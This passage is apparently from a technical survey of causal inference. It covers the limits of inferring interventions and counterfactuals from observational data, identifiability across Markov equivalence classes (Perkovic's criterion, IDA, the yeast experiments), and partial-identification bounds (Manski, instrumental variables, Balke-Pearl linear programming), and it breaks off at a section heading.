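The theorem does not prevent an analyst from predicting interventions when she knows the causal graph. The definition of collapse compares $M$ with every SCM on the same variables, whatever its graph, while an analyst who knows the graph need only consider models that share it. If she knows that the drug comes before recovery and that the two have no common cause, she can reject the population in the table, where the patient's type affects both the drug and recovery. In all the remaining models, $P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$. The original paper warns against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.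 A failure to collapse means only that at least one interventional question remains open, and others may have answers.

"Almost all" depends on a choice of measure, which critics of such arguments object to. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) therefore proves a version that uses topology instead, showing that the experimental distributions that determine every counterfactual form a meager set. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that has no points in the set.

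This notion of smallness has a statistical meaning. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a sequence of tests whose probability of accepting it approaches 1 when it is true and stays below some fixed bound at every sample size when it is false. In Ibeling and Icard's framework, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, and a meager set contains no open set except the empty one. So even a researcher who could run every possible experiment could not verify an assumption that would let her infer counterfactuals in general. For example, if half the patients in each arm of a trial recover, the drug may affect nobody, or it may cure 10% of patients and harm another 10%.

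The topological theorem and the "almost" in the original theorem both concern inferring counterfactuals from experiments. Ibeling and Icard also show that no observational distribution determines all the interventional distributions. This result, which concerns inferring interventions from observation, is simpler and has no exceptions.

### Whether causal discovery refutes the principle

The car with two possible faults looks like a counterexample to Cartwright. An analyst who did not know what the columns meant could infer from the independences that the failure to start caused the lateness, even allowing for latent confounders.

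Pearl's book *Causality* (2000) calls this inferred causation. On its definition, $X$ has a causal influence on $Y$ if a directed path leads from $X$ to $Y$ in every minimal causal structure that fits the observational distribution. A structure is minimal if no other structure that fits can generate a strictly narrower range of distributions. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines reach similar conclusions in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) from three axioms:

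- the causal Markov condition, that each variable is independent of the variables it does not affect, given its direct causes;
- minimality, that removing any arrow from the graph would violate the Markov condition;
- faithfulness.

None of these axioms is about cars or batteries. If the axioms are true, Cartwright's principle is false when we take it to require prior knowledge of particular causes.

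But the axioms are themselves about causes. The hierarchy theorem applies to the car file, so there is a model in which a single hidden variable sets all four columns and none of them affects another. This model fits the file perfectly, and the analyst rejects it only because its independences would be coincidences, which faithfulness forbids. Pearl accepts this and calls faithfulness a mild causal assumption, because it restricts the process that generated the data. So Pearl can consistently define inferred causation and endorse Cartwright's slogan. An analyst who knows no particular causes can still draw causal conclusions from data, but only by making general assumptions about how causes produce probabilities.

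Other apparent exceptions also rely on causal assumptions. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) studies programs made of probabilistic rules, where an intervention deletes a rule. It aims to verify the effects of interventions "from purely probabilistic information", but the proof requires the programs to be faithful to their dependency graphs. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) compares $X \to Y$ with $Y \to X$ by averaging the likelihood over each model's possible parameters. With sufficiently flexible models, the best likelihoods are equal in both directions, but the averages can still differ because the prior describes the cause and the mechanism separately, and so treats the two directions differently.

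Critics have also questioned whether the axioms are true. Cartwright, in *Causation: One Word, Many Things* (2004), lists situations where methods based on them go wrong. Besides cancelling effects, they include these:

- Two quantities can follow the same trend over time without any causal link. In an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise for centuries.
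- A cause that works only some of the time can produce a by-product along with its product. Suppose a chemical process succeeds at random on 80% of days, and releases a pollutant on exactly the days when it succeeds. On days when the process is running, the product and the pollutant are still perfectly correlated, although neither causes the other.
- A dataset can mix populations with different causal structures, or contain only cases that share a common effect of two otherwise unrelated factors.

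Defenders of the Markov condition usually reply that such a dataset omits a variable. In the chemical example, they would add one for whether the reaction succeeded, which would act as a latent common cause. This works if something determines whether the reaction succeeds. If the process is irreducibly random, there may be no earlier state for the new variable to describe. Either way, an analyst has to know something about the chemistry before she can trust the condition, which supports Cartwright's principle in its demanding form.

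Cartwright also doubts that a correct set of causal laws always shows what an intervention would do. Her example is a carburetor. One equation gives the amount of fuel in the chamber, another the airflow, and others the air pressure and the fuel leaving a tube. All of them depend on the shape of the chamber. Changing one equation requires redesigning the carburetor, which changes the others too, so modularity fails. She concludes that modularity is a property of some causal systems, not of causation in general. She agrees that where it holds, questions about interventions have unambiguous answers.

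In *The Grand Leap* (1996), Paul Humphreys and David Freedman raised a different objection to the work of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. They argued that the theorems in that work are about graphs and conditional independence, and that causes come in only through the assumption that there is a true causal graph and the data are faithful to it. They were also unimpressed by the applications to real data. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replied that they had never tried to define causation, but had stated axioms connecting it with probability, much as other sciences state axioms for terms they leave undefined. This is a good defence of their method, but in making it they concede that the causal content is in the axioms. It also leaves open how often the axioms hold. Simulations are little help in answering that, because the simulated data usually come from models that satisfy the axioms.

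The statistician Philip Dawid makes a related objection in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010). A graph that summarizes the independences in passive data has no consequences for interventions until someone adds an assumption that connects the two. Dawid prefers to write this assumption down explicitly, using a variable $F$ for the regime. In the training example, $F = \text{idle}$ means that people choose for themselves, and $F = 1$ means that the employment office enrols everyone. Suppose that the distribution of motivation $L$ is the same in both regimes, and that employment $Y$ is independent of $F$ given $T$ and $L$. Then

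$$P(y \mid F = 1) = \sum_l P(y \mid T=1, l, F = 1)\,P(l \mid F = 1) = \sum_l P(y \mid T=1, l, \text{idle})\,P(l \mid \text{idle}).$$

This is the back-door adjustment formula, and the derivation uses only ordinary conditional probability. Anyone who reads the arrows of a causal graph as direct causes and accepts modularity has already made such assumptions for every variable at once, but Dawid's notation makes it easier to question them one at a time. The notation also shows why passive data cannot test them, since $F$ is idle in every row.

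### What randomized trials assume

If the principle is right, experiments must need causal assumptions too. Spirtes and colleagues claimed that an instance of the causal Markov condition is the foundation of the theory of randomized experiments. Cartwright disagrees, arguing that an ideal trial gives correct results in typical cases where the condition fails, including mixed populations and causes with by-products. The proof of this needs only weaker assumptions.

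In a simple trial where a coin flip determines who is treated, the causal assumptions include that the flip and the outcome have no common cause, that the flip affects the outcome only through the treatment, and that patients take the treatment they are assigned. These assumptions are mostly about the coin and how the trial is run, which the experimenter controls, so she does not need to know what causes the disease.

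However, a table of results does not show whether a coin flip decided the treatment. In the earlier records, half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. If these records came from a large randomized trial, we could conclude that the drug has no effect on the recovery rate. If they came from a clinic, the drug might help a quarter of all patients. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the conclusions differ because of what we know about how patients came to be treated. Pearl reports that statisticians used to insist that randomization has a clear statistical definition, but stopped after he asked them to express it in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables.

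### Reducing causation to probability

Even if causal conclusions need causal assumptions, it may be possible to state those assumptions in the language of probability alone. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, argue that it is. They use a survey of headaches, where $Z$ is the initial severity, $T$ the dose of aspirin and $Y$ the duration:

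$$T = Z^a\,\varepsilon_T, \qquad Y = \frac{Z^b}{T^c}\,\varepsilon_Y.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are positive, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also suffer for longer. The average duration in the survey can therefore rise with the dose even if $c$ is positive, meaning that aspirin works.

To find out what aspirin does, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables, $Z^*$, $T^*$ and $Y^*$, for a hypothetical world in which someone else sets the dose to $t^*$. They write $p$ for probabilities in the observed world and $q$ for probabilities in the hypothetical one, and assume that

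$$q(z) = p(z), \qquad q(y \mid t, z) = p(y \mid t, z).$$

Together with the fixed dose, this gives one joint distribution over both worlds. It follows from ordinary probability theory, without the *do* operator, that the expected duration is proportional to $(t^*)^{-c}$, so a higher dose shortens headaches if $c$ is positive. Mlodozeniec and colleagues still regard Pearl's notation as useful shorthand for joint models of this kind and do not want to abolish it.

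They are right that the notation is optional, but the causal content is in the two equations connecting $p$ and $q$. The survey provides no evidence for these equations because it contains no data from the hypothetical world. If people had reported the severity an hour after taking the tablet, aspirin could have affected $Z$, and the two worlds should share $p(z \mid t)$ instead of $p(z)$. The new model would fit the survey exactly as well as the old one but predict a different result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that causal questions require significant modelling assumptions. They also warn that it matters which graph in a Markov equivalence class someone uses to derive the hypothetical world.

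Mlodozeniec and colleagues see their disagreement with Pearl as mainly about the word "statistical", and they seem to be right. For Pearl, a statistical assumption concerns only the observed variables, so an assumption about $Y^*$ is causal, whereas they count any assumption about a joint distribution as statistical. Neither side believes that we can learn what aspirin does from the survey alone.

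Some Bayesians express the same assumptions as judgements of exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable for someone if the probabilities she assigns do not depend on the order of the variables. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) argues that exchangeability is sufficient for causal inference, without *do* operators or additional independence assumptions. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) shows that if the model covers the world both before and after the intervention, Bayesian inference can reach the same answers as the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for turning interventional probabilities into observational ones.

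The causal assumption here is a judgement about who is exchangeable with whom. If the employment office enrols a new person in training, we might compare her with earlier volunteers who were equally motivated, which gives the ten-point effect. But if the column records confidence after the programme, we should compare her with all earlier volunteers, which gives the 28-point effect. We can use Bayes' rule to work out the consequences of either judgement, but the records are equally consistent with both.

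A more ambitious aim is to reduce causation itself to probability. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys the main philosophical accounts, including those based on conditional probabilities and Bayesian networks, and finds that none provides a complete reductive analysis. *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models* (Mohseni, 2025) disputes that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves causal claims irreducible. It proposes a general reduction of interventional statements to probabilistic ones and a representation theorem in the style of Bruno de Finetti.

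De Finetti proved that someone who regards an infinite sequence of coin tosses as exchangeable must assign probabilities as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. Talk about the bias can then be understood as a summary of beliefs about tosses. A causal counterpart would presumably show that talk about an unknown causal model summarizes beliefs about what people will observe and what will happen when they act. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means that beliefs about passive observations are not enough. The probabilities must also cover the results of actions, or something else that determines those results. An analyst who has only passive records would have to get these probabilities from another source.

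## Causal effects on which all equivalent graphs agree

Someone planning an intervention usually needs to know one effect, not the whole causal graph. Under causal sufficiency and faithfulness, observational data narrow the candidate graphs to a Markov equivalence class. If every graph in the class gives the same value for the effect, the planner does not need to know which graph is true.

Suppose a dataset records whether people exercise ($A$), their mood ($B$), whether they have a low resting heart rate ($C$) and whether they carry a certain gene variant ($D$). The CPDAG has an undirected edge $A - B$ and the arrows $A \to C \leftarrow D$. In one of the class's two graphs, exercise improves mood, and in the other, a good mood leads people to exercise.

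In invented figures, 60% of people who exercise have a low heart rate, compared with 40% of those who do not. If exercise affects mood, exercise has no causes in the graph, so there is nothing to adjust for, and 60% would have a low heart rate if everyone exercised. If mood affects exercise, the back-door formula adjusts for mood:

$$P(c \mid do(a)) = \sum_b P(c \mid a, b)\,P(b) = \sum_b P(c \mid a)\,P(b) = P(c \mid a).$$

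The middle step holds because both graphs imply that heart rate is independent of mood given exercise. The answer is 60% again, so the effect of exercise on heart rate is identifiable. The effects of exercise on mood and of mood on heart rate are not identifiable, because the first exists only in one graph and the second only in the other.

### A criterion for the whole class

An equivalence class can contain trillions of graphs, so checking them one by one is often impossible. Perković (2019), in *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, gives a test that needs only the CPDAG, and that still works after background knowledge has fixed the direction of some plain lines. Call a path from $X$ to $Y$ possibly causal if no arrow points from a later variable on the path to an earlier one. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is identifiable if and only if every possibly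 causal path from $X$ to $Y$ starts with an arrow. (If $X$ is a set of variables, only paths that leave the set at the first step count.)

In the exercise example, the only path from $A$ to $C$ is the arrow $A \to C$. The path from $B$ to $C$ starts with the plain line $B - A$, so the effect of $B$ on $C$ fails the test.

To see why the criterion is necessary, suppose that some possibly causal path starts with a plain line. Then one such path runs $X \to V \to \dots \to Y$ in one graph of the class and $X \leftarrow V \to \dots \to Y$ in another. Perković constructs a linear-Gaussian model in which every variable has variance 1 and only the arrows on this path have nonzero coefficients. Both graphs can generate its distribution. Raising $X$ by one unit raises the mean of $Y$ by the product of the coefficients in the first graph but does not change the mean of $Y$ in the second, so the distribution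 and the CPDAG together do not determine the effect.

The proof that the criterion is sufficient supplies a formula. Take the outcome and every variable with a directed path to it that avoids the treatment, and sort them into groups connected by plain lines. All edges between groups are arrows, so the groups have a causal order. If $B_1, \dots, B_k$ are the groups, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(b_i \mid pa(b_i)),$$

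where the sum runs over the values of all the grouped variables except $Y$. This is the truncated factorization with groups in place of single variables. Equivalent graphs may disagree about the arrows inside a group, but that changes only how they would split $P(b_i \mid pa(b_i))$ into smaller factors, not its value. The criterion ensures that no plain line joins the treatment to any of the groups.

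If the effect of a single treatment on a single outcome is identifiable, it is enough to adjust for the variables that have arrows into the treatment in the CPDAG, leaving out those joined to it by plain lines. If the outcome itself has an arrow into the treatment, the effect is zero.

Background knowledge can make a large difference. Suppose a file on a training programme contains parents' education, parents' income, attendance and later employment, and every pair stays dependent whatever the analyst conditions on. The class then has all 24 complete graphs on four variables, and no effect is identifiable. But the analyst knows that the parents' circumstances came before the training, and the training before the employment. Only two graphs remain, and they differ only in whether education affects income or the reverse. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the parents' education and income, both graphs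 give

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_{v_1, v_2} P(y \mid t, v_1, v_2)\,P(v_1, v_2).$$

Such knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether a path could be causal. Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017), in *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, give the example of a path $B - C - D$, which has no arrows. If an expert adds $D \to B$, the path cannot be causal from $B$ to $D$, because that would create a cycle. The definition of a possibly causal path therefore covers all arrows between variables on the path, including those that are not part of the path itself.

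An expert may also know that one variable causes another without knowing the route. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation of Causal Background Knowledge and its Applications*, use a class of three graphs in which bronchitis lies between smoking and shortness of breath. Knowing that smoking causes shortness of breath leaves only the chain from smoking through bronchitis to shortness of breath, so every effect is identified. In larger graphs, the same kind of knowledge may imply only that $X$ directly causes $A$ or $B$ or both, which no combination of arrows and plain lines can express. Fang and colleagues prove that these leftover either-or statements never affect whether an effect is identifiable, though they can rule out some possible values of an unidentifiable effect.

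Perković's formula also covers cases where adjustment fails, even when the whole graph is known. Suppose a doctor gives a first dose $X_1$, observes a symptom $V$ that depends on it, and then chooses a second dose $X_2$ in the light of the symptom. The symptom and both doses affect recovery $Y$. Adjusting for $V$ would remove the part of the first dose's effect that runs through the symptom, but leaving $V$ out would confound the effect of the second dose. The formula gives

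$$P(y \mid do(x_1, x_2)) = \sum_v P(y \mid x_1, x_2, v)\,P(v \mid x_1),$$

which weights the symptom by how often it follows the first dose.

### IDA

If an effect is not identifiable, the analyst can still work out which values it takes across the class. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced a method for this, which they later named IDA ("intervention-calculus when the DAG is absent"). It assumes causal sufficiency, faithfulness and a joint Gaussian distribution. It estimates the possible effects of $X$ on $Y$ as follows.

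1. Estimate the CPDAG, using an algorithm called PC that tests for conditional independences.
2. Find every set of variables that forms the direct causes of $X$ in some graph of the class.
3. For each set, regress $Y$ on $X$ and the variables in the set, and record the coefficient of $X$. If the set contains $Y$, record 0 instead.
4. Collect the recorded values.

Step 3 works because the direct causes of $X$ satisfy the back-door criterion unless $Y$ is one of them, in which case $X$ cannot affect $Y$.

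Suppose the true graph is $X \to Y \to Z$, with coefficients 0.8 and 0.5 and all variances equal to 1. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is then $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. With unlimited data, the PC algorithm returns $X - Y - Z$, which represents three equivalent graphs.

| Graph | Causes of Y | Effect of Y on Z | Causes of X | Effect of X on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | X | 0.5 | none | 0.4 |
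| X ← Y → Z | none | 0.5 | Y | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Z | 0 | Y | 0 |

The effect of $Y$ on $Z$ is therefore 0.5 in the first two rows and 0 in the last. An analyst who knows that $Z$ cannot cause $Y$ can delete the last row and conclude that the effect is 0.5, even though the line $X - Y$ still has no direction. Without that knowledge, she can conclude only that the effect is 0 or 0.5.

Maathuis and colleagues summarize the values by their smallest absolute value, which is a lower bound on the size of the effect. This bound is 0 for both effects in the table. A bound above 0 would show that the variable has an effect whichever graph is true.

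The global version of IDA lists every graph in the class, as the table does. This soon becomes impractical as the number of covariates grows. In tests, it took an average of 18 seconds with nine covariates, and with fourteen, at least one run in ten was unfinished after 48 hours.

The local version uses only the lines that touch the treated variable. It tries each subset of the neighbours joined to that variable by plain lines as additional causes, and rejects a subset if it creates a new v-structure there. For $Y$ the subsets are the empty set, $\{X\}$, $\{Z\}$ and $\{X, Z\}$. The last would make $Y$ a collider, so it is rejected, and the other three give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as in the global version. For $X$ the subsets are the empty set and $\{Y\}$, which give 0.4 and 0. The global version lists 0 twice because $Y$ causes $X$ in two of the graphs. With 99 covariates, the local version took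 about three seconds.

Maathuis and colleagues prove that the global and local versions always find the same distinct values, since any subset that passes the local check belongs to some graph in the class. The range and the lower bound are therefore the same. The averages can differ, as they do for the effect of $X$ on $Z$, where the global average is 0.13 and the local average is 0.2.

Maathuis and Nandy (2015), in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, argue that how often an effect value repeats across the graphs can be informative. If six graphs give an effect of 1 and one gives -1, they would guess that the effect is positive. This guess assumes that the seven graphs are about equally probable, and since all seven fit the data equally well, only prior beliefs can support that assumption. The fast counting algorithm of Wienöbst and colleagues makes the global version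 practical for analysts who want the counts. The algorithm still works once every line at the treated variable has a fixed direction, because this leaves the same kind of class as an experiment on that variable would.

The local check is not enough for interventions on several variables at once. In the class $X - Y - Z$, $X$ has no causes in one graph and $Z$ has none in another, but no graph in the class has both properties, because $Y$ would then be a collider. Maathuis and Nandy describe an extension called jointIDA, which checks whether the sets of causes are compatible with one another.

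### The yeast test

Maathuis and colleagues first applied IDA to a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, using 71 samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. At their chosen setting, 78% of the genes had a single possible effect on production, and none had more than five, so the ambiguity within the estimated class was small. But with so few samples, the estimated class itself may have been wrong, and they had no experimental results to compare with their estimates.

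*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) compares IDA's predictions with experimental results in yeast. The observational data were activity levels for 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary cultures. The experimental data covered the same genes in 234 strains, each with one gene deleted. From these strains, the researchers calculated the effect of each deleted gene on every other gene, about 1.25 million effects in all, and took the largest 10% as the target. They then ran IDA on only the observational data and counted how many of its 50 largest predicted effects were in the target.

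| Method | Correct among the top 50 |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic-net | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5 on average |

Lasso and Elastic-net are regression methods that select the best predictors among many variables. They use associations without a causal graph, so the gap suggests that the graph added useful information. IDA also did better on simulated networks of ten genes. In five networks, 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2 of its ten largest predictions were right, compared with 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 for Lasso.

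This is impressive for a method whose assumptions a living cell almost certainly violates, although a third of the top 50 were wrong. The test measures only how well IDA picks out large effects, not whether the true effects lie within the ranges it gives.

The learned graph was also unstable. Maathuis and Nandy report that reordering the genes in the yeast data, which should make no difference, greatly changed the skeleton that PC found. Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 lines, and only about 2,000 of them appeared under almost every ordering. A modified algorithm, PC-stable, removes this dependence on order. IDA's estimates also lack a sound measure of uncertainty, because the standard errors from its regressions are calculated as if the estimated CPDAG were correct. Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues recommend using the predictions to choose which experiments to run, which seems the right use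 for them.

### Effects that survive hidden causes

With latent confounders, IDA can give wrong answers even with unlimited data. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, one hidden variable affects $X_1$ and $Y$, another affects $X_2$ and $Y$, and neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ affects $Y$. The measured variables have the same independences as $X_1 \to Y \leftarrow X_2$, which is the only graph in its equivalence class. IDA therefore reports a single nonzero effect for each of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The FCI algorithm would return $X_1$ o→ $Y$ ←o $X_2$, which correctly leaves undetermined whether either variable affects $Y$.

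An analyst can compute effects from a PAG of this kind with the algorithm of Jaber and colleagues, which accepts any set of treatments and any set of outcomes. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence: Completeness Results* (2019), by the same researchers, shows that the algorithm is complete. If the algorithm finds no formula for an effect, then two models that fit the PAG share an observational distribution but disagree about the effect, so no other method could compute the effect from the same information.

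As Perković describes it, the algorithm first replaces the original effect with a larger one, the effect on every variable that might influence the outcome. In a PAG, the larger effect is identifiable exactly when the original one is, but in a CPDAG with background knowledge, the original effect can be identifiable when the larger one is not, so Perković's criterion needed a separate proof.

The PAG for irrigation ($A$), sunshine ($B$), soil moisture ($C$) and crop yield ($Y$) contains one effect of each kind. It has the edges $A$ o→ $C$ ←o $B$, $C \to Y$ and $B \to Y$. The arrow from moisture to yield rules out a latent confounder. Every other path between them runs through sunshine, which is not a collider there in any model that fits the PAG. Adjusting for sunshine is therefore always correct:

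$$P(y \mid do(c)) = \sum_b P(y \mid b, c)\,P(b).$$

The size of sunshine's effect on yield, however, is not identifiable. In one model, sunshine affects yield both directly and through moisture. In another, sunshine affects yield only through moisture, while altitude exactly determines the amount of sunshine and also affects yield directly. Both models can produce the same records, but they predict different gains for a farmer who installs lamps. An arrow in a PAG can therefore show that one variable causes another even when the size of the effect can't be predicted.

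### When the class itself is uncertain

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst knows the right equivalence class, but a failure of faithfulness or a weak statistical test can leave several classes possible. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2025), in *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, study which effects remain identifiable in that case. They call an effect simultaneously identifiable if, for every distribution that fits all the candidate classes, every graph in those classes implies the same value for that effect.

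Their test assumes no hidden causes and has two parts. The effect must satisfy Perković's criterion in each candidate, and each pair of candidates must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- the treated variables that can affect the outcome have the same direct causes in both candidates;
- the candidates become Markov equivalent once we delete the arrows into those treated variables and drop everything that is not upstream of the outcome.

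In the car example, suppose the analyst cannot tell from her data whether flat batteries also damage starter motors. If they do not, every edge in the CPDAG is an arrow, as before. If they do, the two faults are adjacent, so there is no v-structure at the failure to start, and all four edges are plain lines. She knows, however, that the failure to start comes before the lateness, so she can include an arrow from the failure to the lateness in both candidates. The second condition then holds, because only that arrow remains after the deletions. In both candidates, the effect of the failure on lateness is given by the ordinary conditional probability of lateness given the failure. If she did not know the order, the second candidate would allow lateness to cause the failure, and the two candidates would no longer agree on the effect.

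Candidate graphs can agree on an effect even when they disagree about whether a causal path exists. In an example from Teh and colleagues, one CPDAG has a directed path from the treatment to the outcome and the other does not. The treatment has no causes in either graph, so setting it to a value has the same result as observing that value. The treatment and outcome are independent in any distribution that fits both graphs, so the effect is zero in both, and any influence along the path must cancel out.

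Teh and colleagues prove that their test is sufficient but not that it is necessary, so some effects that fail it may still be the same in every candidate. The guarantee also requires the true graph to be in one of the candidate classes. For the house whose heating exactly offsets the weather, a search for the graph with the fewest arrows returns only the wrong class, so the test has no second class to compare it with.

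## Bounds on causal effects that the data do not determine

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the data may limit the values it can take. IDA lists the possible values, assuming there are no latent confounders. If we allow latent confounders, the possible values usually fill an interval, and finding that interval is called partial identification.

### Manski's bounds

Suppose half the patients in a clinic's records took a drug ($X=1$). Of these, 80% recovered ($Y=1$), compared with 40% of the patients who did not take it. To predict the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, we need a rate for each half. The records give 80% for the half who took it, but they don't show how the other half would have done with it. That unknown rate, $q$, could be anything from 0 to 1, so

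$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5\,q$$

lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If nobody took the drug, the unknown would be the rate $r$ at which its users would have recovered without it. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5\,r$$

lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The effect of the drug is the difference between the two probabilities, so it lies between $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$ and $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

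Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit these bounds to James Robins (1989) and the economist Charles Manski (1990), who derived them independently. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write them for each action $x$ as

$$P(x, y) \le P(y \mid do(x)) \le 1 - P(x, y'),$$

where $y'$ is the opposite outcome to $y$. The bounds are sharp, meaning that for each end of the range, some causal model reproduces the records and has exactly that value.

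The range for $do(X=1)$ has width $P(X=0)$, the share of patients whose outcome with the drug is unknown. The range for $do(X=0)$ has width $P(X=1)$. The range for the effect therefore has width $P(X=0) + P(X=1) = 1$. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from -1 to 1, so the records halve the range. More records of the same kind cannot shrink it further. The range always includes 0, because every patient might have had the same outcome with or without the drug.

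These bounds require an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. For an unbounded outcome, such as the Gaussian $Y$ in Models A to D, the range is infinite.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

One possible assumption is monotone response, which here means that the drug never prevents a recovery. Anyone who recovered without it would then also have recovered with it. Since 60% of all patients recovered, at least 60% would recover if everyone took the drug, and at most 60% if nobody did. The average effect is then between 0 and 0.7. The lower limit follows from the assumption alone, because a drug that never prevents a recovery cannot have a negative average effect.

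Tian and Pearl point out that an experiment can refute this assumption. Suppose a trial on the same population finds that 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. In the clinic's records, 60% recovered, so at least 10% of patients recovered but would not have done so with the drug. These patients cannot have taken it, so it would have harmed them. The average effect in the trial is 20 points, so the drug must help at least 30% of patients. The trial alone would show only that it helps at least 20%, not that it harms anyone.

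Another assumption is monotone selection. In the clinic, it might mean that patients who chose the drug were generally healthier, so given the same treatment they would recover at least as often as the others. This assumption lowers the upper limit to the observed difference, 0.4.

| Assumption | Range of the drug's effect |
|---|---|
| None | -0.3 to 0.7 |
| Monotone response | 0 to 0.7 |
| Monotone selection | -0.3 to 0.4 |
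| Both | 0 to 0.4 |
| No latent confounders | exactly 0.4 |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting results in this way, so readers can see how much each assumption contributes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes the more common practice of reporting only a precise estimate that depends on assumptions with little support. He calls this "incredible certitude".

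Assuming monotone selection can sometimes determine the sign of an effect. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. Of those who took it, 500 died, and of the 600 who did not, 500 died. The death rate was thus 0.48 lower among those who took AZT, while the no-assumption range for AZT's effect on the probability of death is -0.7 to 0.3. If the patients who took AZT were on average sicker beforehand, the comparison understates its benefit, and AZT lowers the probability of death by at least 0.48.

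### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that affects the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no latent common cause with the outcome. Suppose the clinic sent a letter recommending the drug to a randomly chosen half of its patients. The figures below are invented, but averaging the two rows gives the original records.

| | Took the drug, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Did not take it, recovered | Did not take it, did not recover |
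|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 61% | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| No letter | 19% | 1% | 35% | 45% |

Because the clinic chose the recipients at random, the recovery rate would be the same in both groups if everyone took the drug. We can calculate Manski's bounds in each group and keep only the values that both allow. The letter group gives 0.61 to 0.81 for $do(X=1)$, and the other group gives 0.19 to 0.99, so the rate is between 0.61 and 0.81. In the same way, the rate for $do(X=0)$ is between 0.35 and 0.55. The effect is therefore between 0.06 and 0.46, which means the drug helps on average.

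If the letter never discouraged anyone from taking the drug, the remaining uncertainty comes from patients who do the same thing with or without the letter. In the letter group, 20% did not take the drug, and in the other group, 20% took it anyway. We see each of these two kinds of patient under only one treatment. The remaining 60%, the compliers, take the drug only if they receive the letter. Their average effect is identifiable. The letter raised the recovery rate from 54% to 66% by changing the behaviour of 60% of patients, so the effect among compliers is $0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2$. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting this figure along with the bounds, because two datasets can give the same bounds but different evidence about compliers.

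### Response types and linear programming

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) gives a method that always finds the sharpest bounds when the instrument, action and outcome are binary. A latent confounder may be arbitrarily complicated, but it can affect a patient's record in only a few ways. The patient might take the drug always, never, only with the letter or only without it. The patient might also recover always, never, only with the drug or only without it. These possibilities combine into 16 types, and the method treats the share of patients in each type as an unknown.

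Each observed probability is the sum of four of these shares. For example, patients who receive the letter, take the drug and recover must be people who take it always or only with the letter, and who recover always or only with the drug. The average effect is the total share who recover only with the drug minus the total share who recover only without it. The equations and the effect are linear in the 16 shares, so a linear program can find the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. These bounds also have a closed form, in which the lower bound is the largest of eight expressions and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others.

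If no combination of shares fits the data, the supposed instrument is invalid. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) uses the program to check for this. The inequality for the training lottery is one of the conditions the data must satisfy.

Linear programming can give narrower bounds than comparing the two groups separately. In a fictitious example from Balke and Pearl, a company mails samples of an antacid to randomly chosen households. Ulcers are more common among people who take the antacid (50% against 26%) and among those who receive a sample (81% against 36%). Intersecting Manski's bounds puts the antacid's effect on ulcers between -0.36 and 0.01. The linear program puts it between -0.23 and -0.15, so the antacid prevents ulcers on average. This result is less paradoxical than it seems because only 31% of people who received a sample took the antacid, compared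 with 64% of the others.

Richardson and colleagues apply the bounds to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with 337 participants. A response meant a reduction in cholesterol of at least 28 units. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, and 8.1% of that group responded, so the response rate without the drug is known. In the group assigned to the drug, 47.3% took it and responded, 13.9% took it and did not respond, and 38.8% did not take it. The response rate if everyone took the drug is therefore between 47.3% and 86.1%, and subtracting 8.1% gives an effect between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points.

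Pearl calls the lower bound guaranteed, but Richardson and colleagues note that this ignores sampling error. If the two groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the lower bound is roughly four points, so the trial is still strong evidence of a large benefit.

### Computing bounds in larger systems

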